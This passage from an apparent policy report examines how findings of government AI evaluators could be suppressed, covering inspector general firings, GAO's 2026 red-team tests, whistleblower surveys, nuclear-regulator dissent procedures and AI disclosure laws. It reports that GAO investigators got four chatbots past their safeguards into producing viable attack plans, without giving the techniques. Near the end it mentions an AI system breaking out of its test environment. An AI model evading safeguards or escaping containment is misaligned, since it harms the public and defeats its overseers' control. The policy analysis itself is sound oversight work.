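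On this reasoning, courts can hardly ever enforce the notice rule by reinstating an inspector general. A president who breaks the rule deprives the inspector general of only a month's work, and a judge will regard that loss as too small to justify reinstatement. The plaintiffs also argued that weakened oversight would encourage wrongdoing and so harm the public, but they still did not get an order. Back pay might compensate them, but it would not bring back an independent investigator while the investigation still mattered.

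Spector reported that Reyes put the case on hold. Law & Crime's *Federal judge says it's 'obvious' Trump broke the law* (2025) noted that a major Supreme Court case about presidential dismissals was already pending. The Supreme Court has since struck down the job protections of members of the Federal Trade Commission, according to CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test* (2026). That ruling did not concern inspectors general, whose protection is weaker because it does not limit a president's reasons for dismissing them. The ruling still makes it look less likely that the eight will return to office, and none appears to have done so.

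The mass dismissal is weaker evidence of retaliation than Atkinson's, because Trump removed inspectors general from many agencies at once and gave them all the same vague reason. But it may matter more to an AI evaluator's staff. Someone at CAISI who wanted to report a suppressed finding would have to trust an official whom the president can unlawfully replace without a court reversing the decision.

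### A tester that works for Congress

GAO ran its own AI tests in 2026 and reported dangerous results about American products. Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, had asked it how people could misuse commercial AI tools in ways that would threaten national security and the economy. She asked as the ranking member, or senior minority-party member, of the Joint Economic Committee (MeriTalk, 2026).

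In spring 2026 GAO's investigators posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, without telling the companies. They randomly assigned two platforms to a scenario about a mass-casualty bombing and two to one about an attack on the electrical grid. Every platform resisted at some point, but in less than 12 hours each produced information that could help someone plan an attack, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. The investigators checked the information through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and judged the resulting plans largely viable.

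The companies raised reasonable objections. Anthropic pointed out that GAO had not measured how much the chatbots added to what a person could find without them, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). GAO accepted that it had run too few trials for statistical significance and that they did not support comparisons between platforms. OpenAI reran the requests behind 325 responses on its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and said that it generally refused more often and offered safer alternatives. International Business Times UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) notes that the report includes no independent check of this result. The tests are good evidence that the safeguards could fail in spring 2026, but much weaker evidence of how much danger the chatbots added.

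GAO withheld the prompts, the attack instructions and the techniques its investigators had used to get past the safeguards. It also did not disclose which platform had produced which plan. It said disclosure could help others reproduce the tests. Kevin Walsh, the GAO director in charge, told Cybernews (*Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*, 2026) that there had been "rigorous internal debate" about whether to release the research, but that staying quiet would have been like "putting your head in the sand".

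Leaving out the platforms' names was more debatable than leaving out the dangerous details. Readers lost little here because all four platforms had failed. If only one had failed, anonymity would have shielded its developer, cast suspicion on the other three, and kept outsiders from pressing the right company to fix its model. A finding about a pause threshold would be useless without the model's name.

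### Who set the delay

GAO dated the report 16 October and released it on 18 November, 33 days later. Hassan probably set the delay, since GAO has long let the legislator who requested a report hold it back for up to 30 days. The dates roughly fit, as the 30 days ended on Sunday 15 November and the report came out the following Wednesday, but this is an inference from GAO's usual practice.

The congressional elections of 3 November fell within the gap. There is no evidence that they affected the timing, and an opposition senator who wanted to embarrass the government would have had more reason to release the report before the vote. But a legislator who controls the release date can choose it for political advantage. A direct report moves some control over timing from the minister to a politician with different interests, so a law that relies on direct reports should also set a publication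 date.

A 33-day delay was tolerable for tests of chatbots that anyone could already use, although the tests were at least several months old by then and the companies said they had since improved their products. The same delay would make a report on a model due for release in two weeks too late to influence the release decision.

### The executive and legislative routes compared

An evaluator inside the executive depends on an inspector general to alert Congress if officials suppress its findings. GAO reports to Congress directly.

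| | CAISI, with the Commerce Department's inspector general | GAO |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models | Developers supply them voluntarily, often with safeguards reduced | No agreed access; it tested products on the market |
| Secret material | Staff can work with it, but officials above them control publication | It can publish its own evidence, but agencies can restrict what they supply |
| Majority party | The president's officials control the findings; the majority in Congress decides whether to pursue an inspector general's letter | Members of either party can request work; the majority controls hearings and bills |
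| Money and jobs | The president can dismiss the inspector general, and officials can replace CAISI's head | Congress sets the budget; the president cannot dismiss the head |

GAO's greatest weakness is its limited access to models. A pause threshold such as OpenAI's "Critical" applies while a company is still developing a model, but GAO tested only models the public could buy. Developers may not volunteer more access. When GAO asked commercial developers about their training data for an earlier study, they disclosed little beyond high-level information. An evaluator that cannot see a model before release can warn the public only afterwards, too late to stop the release.

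GAO could instead ask CAISI for its unpublished results, because it has a legal right to agencies' records. A recent audit suggests this would be slow at best. From March 2025 to September 2026, GAO examined how six agencies had protected their data from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the president's cost-cutting programme. The Small Business Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs did not answer its requests, according to FedScoop's *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* (2026). Three other agencies left some questions unanswered, citing litigation or "the nature of the information".

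The sixth was the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which, like CAISI, is part of the Commerce Department. Its general counsel doubted that GAO had authority to audit an agency at the request of a committee's ranking member. GAO replied that it had ample authority but did not get the records. The full title of the resulting report, GAO's *DOGE* (2026), includes the statement that Congress and the public "lack assurance" that the agencies had protected their systems.

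The White House was no more forthcoming in a second audit, about DOGE staff's ethics training and financial disclosures. MeriTalk's *GAO Says Missing Records Obscure DOGE Ethics, Disclosure Compliance* (2026) reported that the Executive Office of the President did not respond to GAO's requests for the records. GAO also asked 25 agencies, of which nine supplied records, six said they had no relevant staff, and ten supplied nothing or supplied records too late. Two former officials told the Associated Press that White House officials now direct some of CAISI's work. If so, GAO would have to seek some information about that work from the same office that did not respond to its earlier requests.

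GAO could at least report these refusals, much as SIGAR, the inspector general for Afghanistan, listed the figures it could no longer publish. Legislators learned who had refused and the reasons given, but not what the records contained. They could not learn from a similar list that a model could attack a bank.

GAO's AI tests avoided this problem because the investigators produced their own evidence using commercial products, so no agency had supplied material that it could then classify. By contrast, the F-35 review that defence officials blocked relied on Pentagon data. A law that gave GAO early access to models through CAISI would therefore make GAO's findings more useful but also easier for officials to restrict. An agreement directly with developers would reduce that risk, but they would probably want to control what GAO published.

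GAO depends less on the majority party than a committee does, as Hassan's request shows. Republicans have also asked it for work on AI. In March, Pfluger (2026), who chairs a House homeland security subcommittee, wrote to GAO about terrorists' use of generative AI. Both requests concerned misuse by outsiders, which neither party minds investigating. A request to find out why the Commerce Department had stopped publishing CAISI's assessments would embarrass the president, so it would be much more likely to come from the opposition.

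That makes NOAA's legal argument important. If agencies could refuse any audit that a ranking member requested, GAO would find it hardest to investigate a president whose party controlled Congress, when the majority is least willing to investigate. GAO can also start work on its own initiative, which would avoid the legal argument but expose GAO to the blame. Sitting on the relevant committees does not ensure that minority legislators hear about AI tests either. The Democratic senators who had to write to the administration for answers in August 2026 included Kirsten Gillibrand, who sits on both the Intelligence and Armed Services committees, according to the Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand's *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026).

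The majority still decides what happens after a report arrives. Hassan obtained her report while in the minority, but she could promise a hearing on AI safety only because Democrats had won both chambers and she was about to chair the Senate's homeland security committee.

The majority in Congress also controls GAO's budget. Congress closed its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and in 2025 House Republicans proposed cutting GAO's funding by about half, in a year when GAO had repeatedly found that the administration was unlawfully withholding money that Congress had approved. Congress rejected the cut that November and kept the budget roughly level. GAO had enough defenders that year, but it may not have them every year. An evaluator inside a department is exposed to pressure from the executive branch as well as Congress, because the president proposes its budget and officials can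 move its staff to other work.

The comptroller general, who heads GAO, is much better protected than an inspector general, with a 15-year term that only Congress can end early. But the last full term expired in December 2025, and GAO had an acting head when Pfluger wrote in March. The president nominates the successor, subject to Senate confirmation, so a president who cannot dismiss a comptroller general may still get to choose a sympathetic one.

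A legislature could connect the two routes, since each is strongest where the other is weak. It could require CAISI to send GAO a copy of each finding on the day the finding goes to the Commerce Secretary, including any secret parts, which cleared GAO staff would hold. GAO would not have to ask a reluctant department for records, and officials who wanted to suppress a finding would have to explain why to an auditor who had already read it.

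## Surveys of government scientists and of staff who filed dissents

Inspectors general and auditors depend on someone telling them that a finding is missing, but a survey can reach a scientist who deleted a paragraph at a manager's request and told nobody.

### Who answers

The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), an American advocacy group, has surveyed federal scientists since the mid-2000s. Early rounds usually covered one agency. In 2006 UCS sent 38 questions to 5,918 scientists at the Food and Drug Administration, and hundreds reported significant interference with their work. A year into President Trump's first term, UCS and Iowa State University surveyed scientists at 16 agencies (UCS, 2018).

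Union leaders in Canada ran similar surveys in 2013 and 2017.

| Survey | Invited | Answered | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCS, 2018 | Over 63,000 | Nearly 5,000 | Under 8% |
| UCS, 2022 | 46,616 | 1,828 | 3.9% |
| Canadian union, 2013 | 15,398 | 4,069 | 26.4% |
| Canadian union, 2017 | 16,377 | 3,025 | 18.5% |

The two American surveys had sharply different results. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *New Survey Offers First Look into Science in the Trump Era* (2018) reported "profound problems". In the 2022 survey, scientists at six agencies under President Biden reported better morale and working conditions, which the Union's *Getting Science Back on Track* (2023) credits to stronger scientific-integrity policies. Negin's *Ask a Scientist* (2023) called the results the most favourable since the surveys began.

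The response rates are too low to support much of this. Suppose, for example, that 10 per cent of scientists have experienced interference. If anger makes them three times as likely as their colleagues to answer, 25 per cent of the answers will report interference. If fear makes them a third as likely, under 4 per cent will. With so few people answering, either is possible. PEER, which knew the method well because it had helped UCS run its early surveys, called the 2022 sample small and self-selected. But it also doubted that agencies had improved as much as UCS suggested.

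Even with better response rates, nobody could separate the effect of Biden's policies from that of his election. Scientists who disliked Trump may have answered general questions about their agency more favourably after he left office. The surveys also covered different sets of agencies.

The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) does not appear to have repeated the survey since 2022. For the second Trump administration, its *Attacks on Science Tracker* (2026) counts individual cases, so it misses interference that nobody noticed. The Wildlife Society and 13 other scientific groups surveyed tens of thousands of scientists about the policy changes since January 2025, but the respondents were members of scientific societies, many of whom don't work for the government, and the questions were mainly about damage to research.

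### Canada before and after a right to speak

The Professional Institute of the Public Service of Canada (PIPSC) is the largest union of Canadian government scientists. In 2013 it hired the polling company Environics to ask members about interference under Conservative prime minister Stephen Harper. Since 2007, Environment Canada had required communications staff to coordinate its scientists' media interviews, and other departments had copied the rule.

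The most useful question in PIPSC's *The Big Chill* (2013) asked how often anyone had told members, for non-scientific reasons, "to exclude or alter technical information or your conclusions" in a government document. Six per cent answered "often", 18 per cent "sometimes", 19 per cent "rarely" and 32 per cent "never", and 25 per cent said the question did not apply to them. About 980 people chose "often" or "sometimes". Even if nobody who ignored the survey had ever received such a request, 6 per cent of everyone invited would have received them often or sometimes.

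Some of these requests were probably proper, since a manager who removes a trade secret or a security detail also has a non-scientific reason. The question did not separate such edits from political ones, and it also covered requests from businesses and campaign groups. Counting only requests from managers and political appointees, the combined figure for "often" and "sometimes" was 19 per cent. The question did not cover whether the scientists had complied.

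PIPSC repeated most of its questions in 2017, after Justin Trudeau's Liberals had taken office. PIPSC's *Defrosting Public Science* compares the two rounds.

| What members reported | 2013 | 2017 | Period the question covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| They could not speak freely to the media about their work | 90% | 53% | The present, both times |
| They could not publicly raise a harmful decision without fear of censure or retaliation | 86% | 73% | The present, both times |
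| Managers or press officers had stopped them answering a question | 37% | 20% | Five years, then since 2015 |
| They knew of cases where their department withheld information and so misled people | 48% | 29% | No limit, then since the Liberals took office |
| They knew of cases where political interference compromised health, safety or the environment | 50% | 23% | No limit, then since October 2015 |

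The last three rows are hard to interpret because the second survey covered a shorter period. Even if managers had kept blocking scientists at the 2013 rate, the share reporting it over the 20 months or so since the election could have ranged from about 14 per cent, if managers blocked different people at random each year, to 37 per cent, if they always blocked the same people. The actual figure was 20 per cent, so it is unclear whether managers blocked scientists less often.

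Another weakness of the last two rows is that they count people who know of a case, so one notorious case could account for hundreds of answers.

The first two rows are comparable, and the fall from 90 to 53 per cent is too large to dismiss as chance, but its cause is much harder to identify. In November 2015 a minister declared scientists free to speak to the media, and in May 2016 the government cancelled Harper's communications policy. In December 2016 the union, PIPSC, reached tentative contracts that recognised scientists' right to speak about their research and required departments with ten or more scientists to adopt integrity policies. PIPSC ran its second survey about six months later, so the contractual right had had less time to take effect than the earlier changes. The union also had an interest in the results, since it had negotiated the clause and wanted stronger protection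 for whistleblowers.

Fear of retaliation fell much less, by 13 points. This is some evidence that the answers reflected more than political mood, because scientists who simply preferred the Liberals should have become less fearful as well as freer to speak. Some members blamed middle managers who still enforced the old rules. Debi Daviau, the union's president, said of the new communications policy that "nobody seemed to know about it".

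A similar clause in an AI evaluator's contract would let its staff explain a published finding to reporters, and perhaps correct a minister who misdescribed it. It would not make public a finding that officials had classified. Most scientists would probably accept that limit. In 2013, 61 per cent of respondents thought the government should share findings with some restrictions, such as for national security, and 37 per cent wanted no restrictions.

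### How the nuclear regulator handles dissent

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear power plants, has two formal procedures for staff who disagree with it. An employee can file a non-concurrence against a draft that managers are still reviewing, or a differing professional opinion against a position the agency has adopted. The agency's *NRC Differing Professional Opinion Program* (2023) sets out the second procedure.

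The employee describes the disagreement on a form, and the programme's manager checks that it qualifies. The agency then consults the employee and appoints a panel of colleagues who know the subject. The panel reports to a senior manager, usually the head of the office concerned, who decides and gives written reasons. The employee has 15 working days to appeal to the agency's top staff official or, for some offices, to the commissioners. An employee who wants confidentiality can ask a manager to file instead. Whatever the outcome, the employee must carry out any work that follows from the decision.

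The file stays out of public view until the case closes. The programme's manager then asks the dissenter whether the agency should consider publishing it. If the dissenter says yes, the official who ruled on the dissent decides which parts to release, and the dissenter can have their name removed. If the dissenter says no, the file stays internal, though anyone can request it under the Freedom of Information Act. When the agency invites public comment on a document and a related dissent is already public, the notice must mention the dissent.

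This is weaker than publishing a dissent alongside the official conclusion, and it is also slow. The 2023 rules set goals of 135 working days for the decision, 77 for an appeal and 10 for reviewing the file before release. Including the 15 days allowed for filing an appeal, a dissent could take 160 working days (about seven months) to become public, or 237 (about eleven months) if there is an appeal.

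According to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026), the agency revised both procedures on 6 March 2026 to cut the time each dissent takes, as part of a drive for faster licensing. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) had recommended ways to settle dissents without escalating them. Settling dissents early saves time but could leave less of a record to publish.

### How dissenters fared

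The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2014) reports that its staff filed only 28 differing professional opinions from 2004 to 2014. The agency surveyed the 12 filers who still worked there, and nine replied. All nine said that managers had heard their views, eight said the agency had treated them fairly, and six had received an award. The agency did not survey filers who had left, and those it treated worst may have been the most likely to leave.

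People who had used the other procedure, non-concurrence, reported much worse experiences. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) reports that 75 per cent of them said they received poor performance reviews afterwards, 63 per cent felt excluded from work activities, and 25 per cent said supervisors or colleagues had verbally abused them. Only 32 per cent thought managers had fully considered their views.

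It is hard to know how far dissent caused the poor reviews. The agency's inspector general checked some of these claims in 2010 and confirmed that several people had received lower ratings right after they filed, but he could not establish that filing was the cause.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission later studied reprisals more broadly and released a redacted copy of the study in its *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018). It withheld what the dissenters said and how many replied, saying the groups were so small that readers could identify people. The unredacted text shows that some who filed differing professional opinions believed the agency had reassigned them, excluded them from work or marked down their performance.

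*NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (Lochbaum, 2018) published a leaked copy of one blacked-out page. Lochbaum, a nuclear engineer at the Union of Concerned Scientists, noticed percentages such as 11 and 22, which fit one and two people out of nine. These were probably the same nine people whose favourable answers the agency had publicised in 2014. If so, the agency published the survey's praise and later withheld the complaints, though more people gave praise than complained.

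In the 2016 round, every answer on the page was either 0 or 100 per cent, so Lochbaum thought perhaps only one person had replied. But he said more than one filer had privately told him they had reported negative consequences.

Surveys of the agency's whole staff are more reliable, because nearly 80 per cent of employees typically answer them. The share who thought it was safe to speak up at the agency rose from 45 per cent in 1998 to 77 per cent in 2015, and nearly all of that improvement came before 2009. In 2015 about a third of staff still believed that using either procedure harmed a career, and about half didn't know. The procedures' contribution to the improvement is hard to judge, because the differing-opinion programme already existed when confidence was low and an employee, in 1994, called filing a dissent "suicidal to your career".

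### Pressure that leaves no document

Formal records capture little of the reprisal that staff describe in surveys. When the agency's enforcement office asked the inspector general, the staff union and other offices for reports of reprisal against people who had raised concerns, it found about five in three years, and a case history based on complaints would include only those. Yet in the 2015 survey, 20 per cent of staff had heard, within the past year, of someone who suffered a negative reaction for disagreeing. Many of them may have heard about the same person, so the two figures don't measure the same thing.

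The number of dissents is just as hard to interpret. About 15 per cent of staff in 2015 said they would not use the procedures, and 82 per cent of those, or roughly one employee in eight overall, cited fear of the consequences. Two or three dissents a year, at an agency that makes hundreds or thousands of decisions, could therefore reflect agreement or fear. Formal votes at the Federal Reserve also understated how often members disagreed.

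In the Canadian survey, one scientist reported that managers had told staff "off the record" to refer questions about some delayed climate figures to the press office, because an email could have been released under the access-to-information law. A publication duty that covered an AI evaluator's drafts and emails might also encourage officials to give such instructions aloud, leaving no record of the interference.

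PIPSC did not ask members in 2013 whether they had dropped a line of research or left a result out of a report because they expected managers to dislike it. Asking an AI evaluator's staff these questions may be the only way to detect narrowing of research that happens before anyone designs a test. The questions would need to cover a fixed period, such as the past year, and separate security edits, which are routine in that work, from other edits. The survey should also include people who have left. At the NRC, 7 per cent of departing staff who answered an exit survey from 2014 to early 2017 gave fear of reprisal as one reason for leaving.

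Anonymity would be harder to protect at an AI evaluator, where perhaps only a handful of people work on each kind of danger. If the evaluator's own ministry ran the survey, officials could cite anonymity to withhold the results, as the NRC did. An outside body could combine the answers from several evaluators or several years and publish totals that identify nobody.

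## What AI laws and bills require to be published or reported

Surveys can reveal that officials pressed evaluators to drop a finding, but forcing its release usually takes a law. In early December 2026, no federal law required CAISI to publish its findings. Several bills in Congress would establish CAISI in law or require developers to publish their own safety findings. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union already had disclosure laws.

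How well each law or bill would resist suppression depends partly on who releases a finding and by when, who may withhold it, whether they must declare that they withheld it, and whether the text specifies what evaluators test.

### The bill that would write CAISI into law

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), H.R. 9363, is the bill most directly about the evaluator. It would establish CAISI in law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 18 June 2026 with cosponsors from both parties. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously a week later, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte offered but withdrew amendments to raise the authorised budget from $20 million a year to $100 million and to lift a cap on specially hired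 experts.

The publication clause in the U.S. House of Representatives text dated 16 June, headed "Optional publication", lets the centre's director publish evaluations "as the Director determines appropriate" and sets no deadline. CAISI could already publish in 2026 until officials reportedly told it to stop, so this clause would not have prevented the halt. It might give some legal protection to a director who published against instructions, but the Secretary of Commerce appoints the director, and nothing in the bill prevents the director's dismissal.

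A confidentiality clause bars the centre from publishing information a developer has provided unless the developer consents. It also exempts that information from the Freedom of Information Act and stops any government from using it to regulate the developer. The consent requirement clearly covers documents and designs, but it is less clear whether it covers test scores, because the centre produces them itself by testing a model the developer supplied. The better reading is probably that the scores belong to the centre. A developer facing a damaging finding would argue the opposite, and a cautious director might ask for consent anyway.

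The bill would require the Secretary to report to Congress each year, 90 days after the president submits a budget. The report would have to cover the centre's finances, goals and staffing, international competition, and new AI capabilities that could affect national security. It would not have to list the evaluations the centre had finished, their results, or anything officials had withheld. The director could bypass the Commerce Department, but only to send assessments to the National Security Council and the White House science office. That would help if a Commerce official were blocking a finding, but not if the White House were.

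The centre would have to evaluate advanced models from American companies and foreign adversaries. This requirement is firmer than the U.S. House of Representatives' *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), an April bill under which the centre's activities "may include" evaluations. The difference matters because officials disagree about the centre's purpose. At a January hearing, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*, Obernolte called the centre's model evaluations essential, while Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, wanted it to focus on standards.

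H.R. 9363 doesn't require a minimum number of tests, and developers would still supply their models voluntarily. The director would also decide which models count as "covered frontier systems" and could change the definition at any time. A director under pressure could therefore narrow the definition to exclude an inconvenient model without breaking the law. The bill names cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, but not models that deceive people or escape control.

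### The draft that came before it

H.R. 9363 is one of 11 bills split from the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a 269-page discussion draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. They split the draft because it would have had to go through as many as eight House committees, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

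In the draft, the centre's director made the yearly report to Congress, but in H.R. 9363, two weeks later, the Secretary did. The report's contents were similarly general in both versions, so Congress would not have learned about individual findings from either. Still, a director who signs a report can choose its emphasis and is harder to overrule quietly. Neither version ruled out clearance by superiors, so even the draft did not guarantee that the director could report to Congress directly.

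The draft also provided for outside auditors, called independent verification organisations. Under section 112, they would audit large developers twice a year, and whenever the director asked, and report to the director, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The director would then publish periodic summaries of the audits, with any redactions the director thought necessary to protect trade secrets, national security and public safety. The draft sets no dates for these summaries and requires only aggregate findings, so readers might not learn which developer had failed. Its section on the centre has no clause about publishing the centre's own evaluations.

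### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan moved the audit provisions into the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. They introduced the bill on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and the House referred it to two committees. The bill puts the duty to publish on developers instead of the government.

Every developer of a frontier model, meaning one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, would have to publish a report by the time it releases the model, including its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. Larger developers would also need a yearly outside audit of whether they follow their own safety plans. The largest, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire a government-licensed auditor. This auditor would report at least every six months to the developer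 and a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security simultaneously. The developer would then have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

The bill has better rules on declaring redactions than H.R. 9363 does. A developer may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, its methods of preventing risk, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why. The auditor must also describe any limit on what it could examine, which would help readers notice if the audit's scope was narrowed. If a federal or state attorney general thinks a redaction goes too far, the Under Secretary must review it within 30 days. Journalists and members of the public can't ask for a review, and the Under Secretary, whom the Secretary appoints, alone decides the outcome.

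The bill's publication requirement is weakest for the most serious findings. If an auditor reports on 1 January that a developer's safeguards are adequate and concludes on 2 January that they are not, it must send a supplementary report to the Under Secretary and the developer within seven days. But only the regular reports must be published, so the public might not find out until the next one, which could be due on 1 July and published on 31 July.

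An auditor that sees an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary may then suspend the model. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), Congress would receive each suspension order and a report every six months on how the Secretary had used the power. The summary does not mention a report on warnings the Secretary ignored, which Congress would most need to see if the government were protecting a leading developer.

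The Secretary would also have a reason not to publish methods for measuring danger. If published methods exist, the Secretary must apply them in a written technical assessment before suspending a model. Without them, the Secretary can skip that step and rely more on judgement.

Developers could postpone publishing their report on a model that they release only under confidentiality for security reasons, provided they send the report to the Under Secretary. This would suit a model that only the military uses. It would also delay publication when a developer first gives a model to a few trusted companies, as OpenAI did with Astra, if those companies had to keep the model confidential for security reasons.

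The Under Secretary could raise the size threshold for frontier models but not lower it. Suppose a dangerous model needs 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train today, and better methods cut that by three-quarters. A new model with the same abilities would need 0.75 × 10²⁶ operations and fall outside the law, and only Congress could extend the law to cover it. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes the same criticism of the threshold and predicts that the office would be "unprepared" and "underpowered".

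The bill would let state attorneys general opt in to receive the auditors' referrals and reports, including supplementary reports. This may be its most useful protection against suppression, though its sponsors don't present it as one. If a Commerce Secretary withheld a warning, several state officials, some of them from the other party, would still have a copy. The bill doesn't make clear whether they could publish it, but they could at least sue the developer if it breached its own duties.

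In a press release reproduced by Capitol Releases, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", though he noted some flaws.

The bill's future was uncertain by the end of the year. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined package in December, but none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September, Saxena reported. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that in November Trahan was rewriting the bill and might advance it without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her version would require more incident reporting, along with disclosures and audits of AI systems that help to build their successors. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors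 would have to reintroduce it.

### Telling Congress within 48 hours

The AI Incident Reporting Act, proposed by Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, would give developers seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous activity, including a model's ability to attack critical infrastructure, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. In the gravest cases, the department would then have 48 hours to notify congressional leaders and the chairs of the relevant committees.

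This bill comes closer than the other federal bills to getting an individual finding to Congress while members can still act on it. But the Commerce Department would send the notice and decide which models the law covers and, in effect, which cases are grave enough to report. Its lawyers could argue that a case fell outside the definition, as Justice Department lawyers did with the 2019 complaint. The duty to notify Congress also starts with a developer's report, so a danger that only CAISI had found might not trigger it.

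The American AI Security Act would provide for reviews by the National Security Agency. Because that agency normally works in secret, the public would learn nothing from the reviews unless the bill explicitly required at least the conclusions to be published.

### State laws that Washington does not control

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the model for much of the FRONTIER Act. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a model, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. They may redact sensitive material but must describe what they removed and justify it, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow. They must also report serious incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days.

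From 2027, that office must send the legislature and the governor a yearly summary of the incidents. The summary is anonymous and aggregated, so legislators could learn that developers had lost control of models three times, but not which models or developers were involved. The office must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security, and it doesn't have to say what it left out.

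SB 53's scope is harder to change than that of the federal bills. A state department recommends updates to the law's definitions each year, but only the legislature can make them, so an official can't quietly exclude a model. But developers decide how to test their own models, and the state has no evaluator to check the results.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows a similar approach but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator that will publish yearly reports. Illinois's SB 315 adds outside audits.

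These laws don't cover CAISI's findings, but disclosures made under them may show that findings exist. SB 53 requires large developers to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in their assessments. If a developer mentioned that CAISI had tested its model, the public would know there were results to request. It is unclear whether a government tester counts as an outside evaluator under SB 53.

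A federal law could remove this protection. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting rules on developers for catastrophic risk. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Trahan's November version would override only state laws that are less strict. If Congress passed the original bill, a Commerce Department that wanted to protect a developer would have fewer independent sources to worry about, although state attorneys general would still receive audits.

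### The EU's evaluators and their scientific panel

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can legally demand access to AI models, a power CAISI lacks. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose AI model when it can't otherwise tell whether a company is complying, or to investigate risks that could affect the whole EU. It can require access through the company's software interface or to the source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the testing. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could enforce the rules on these models with fines.

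The EU AI Act doesn't require the Commission to publish its evaluations. Article 78 requires everyone who applies the Act to keep the information they obtain confidential, to protect trade secrets, source code, inspections and security. People can request Commission documents under the EU's general access rules, but the Commission can refuse in order to protect an investigation or a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

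The Act's independent scientific panel can raise a "qualified alert" under Article 90 if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. An alert must set out the facts and reasons, which makes it harder to dismiss than an informal complaint. But it goes to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, and the Commission chose the panel's members. The Commission may then investigate, after informing a board of representatives from the member states. If the Commission does nothing, Article 90 doesn't clearly require it to tell the board about the alert, and it doesn't require anyone to tell the public.

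The Commission, like the British government, has few leading developers of its own to protect, but it might still hold back a finding about a European company, or about an American one during a trade dispute. The panel could warn the Commission in either case but could not force it to act.

### How the texts compare

The last column shows where each text allows officials or developers to classify or redact a finding, narrow the testing, or not test.

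| Text | Who releases what, and when | Who may withhold | Must they declare it? | Does the law fix the scope? | Room left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9363 | Director may publish evaluations, with no deadline; Secretary reports yearly to Congress | Director; developers, for information they provide | No | No; director defines which models count | Classify, narrow, not test |
| Great American AI Act draft | Director publishes summaries of audits, with no set dates, and reports yearly to Congress | Director; developers, for information they provide | Not for the director's redactions | For audits, a size threshold; for the centre's own tests, no | Classify, narrow, not test |
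| FRONTIER Act | Developers publish risk reports by release and the largest publish audits within 30 days | Developers, with review by the Under Secretary | Yes, with reasons | Partly; officials can raise the size threshold | Redact, narrow |
| California's SB 53 | Developers publish risk reports by release; state office sends yearly summary from 2027 | Developers; state office, in its summary | Developers, yes; state office, no | Size threshold, yes; choice of tests, no | Redact, narrow |
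| EU AI Act | Nobody has to publish an evaluation | Commission | No | No; Commission decides what to evaluate | Keep confidential, narrow, not test |

The laws that require developers to publish have firmer deadlines and clearer rules on redaction than the laws about government evaluators. A developer would have to explain why it redacted a paragraph, but the government could withhold a whole evaluation without giving a reason. Legislators may find it easier to impose duties on companies than on the executive branch, which has to administer the law and, in the United States, can veto the bill.

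### The case for confidentiality

The argument for H.R. 9363's consent rule is that developers supply models voluntarily and might stop if they feared publication or regulation. The bar on using findings for regulation may also give officials less reason to suppress them, but it makes the findings less useful for stopping a dangerous release.

The FRONTIER Act's secrecy rules have a different purpose, because the bill requires developers to hand over information. Auditors need to see unredacted material, but publishing how a company prevents misuse could show attackers how to get around its safeguards. The bill therefore gives the government the full report, exempts that report from the Freedom of Information Act and lets the public read a redacted copy. Supporters still present the bill mainly as a disclosure measure. After an AI system broke out of its developer's test environment, cosponsor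 Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

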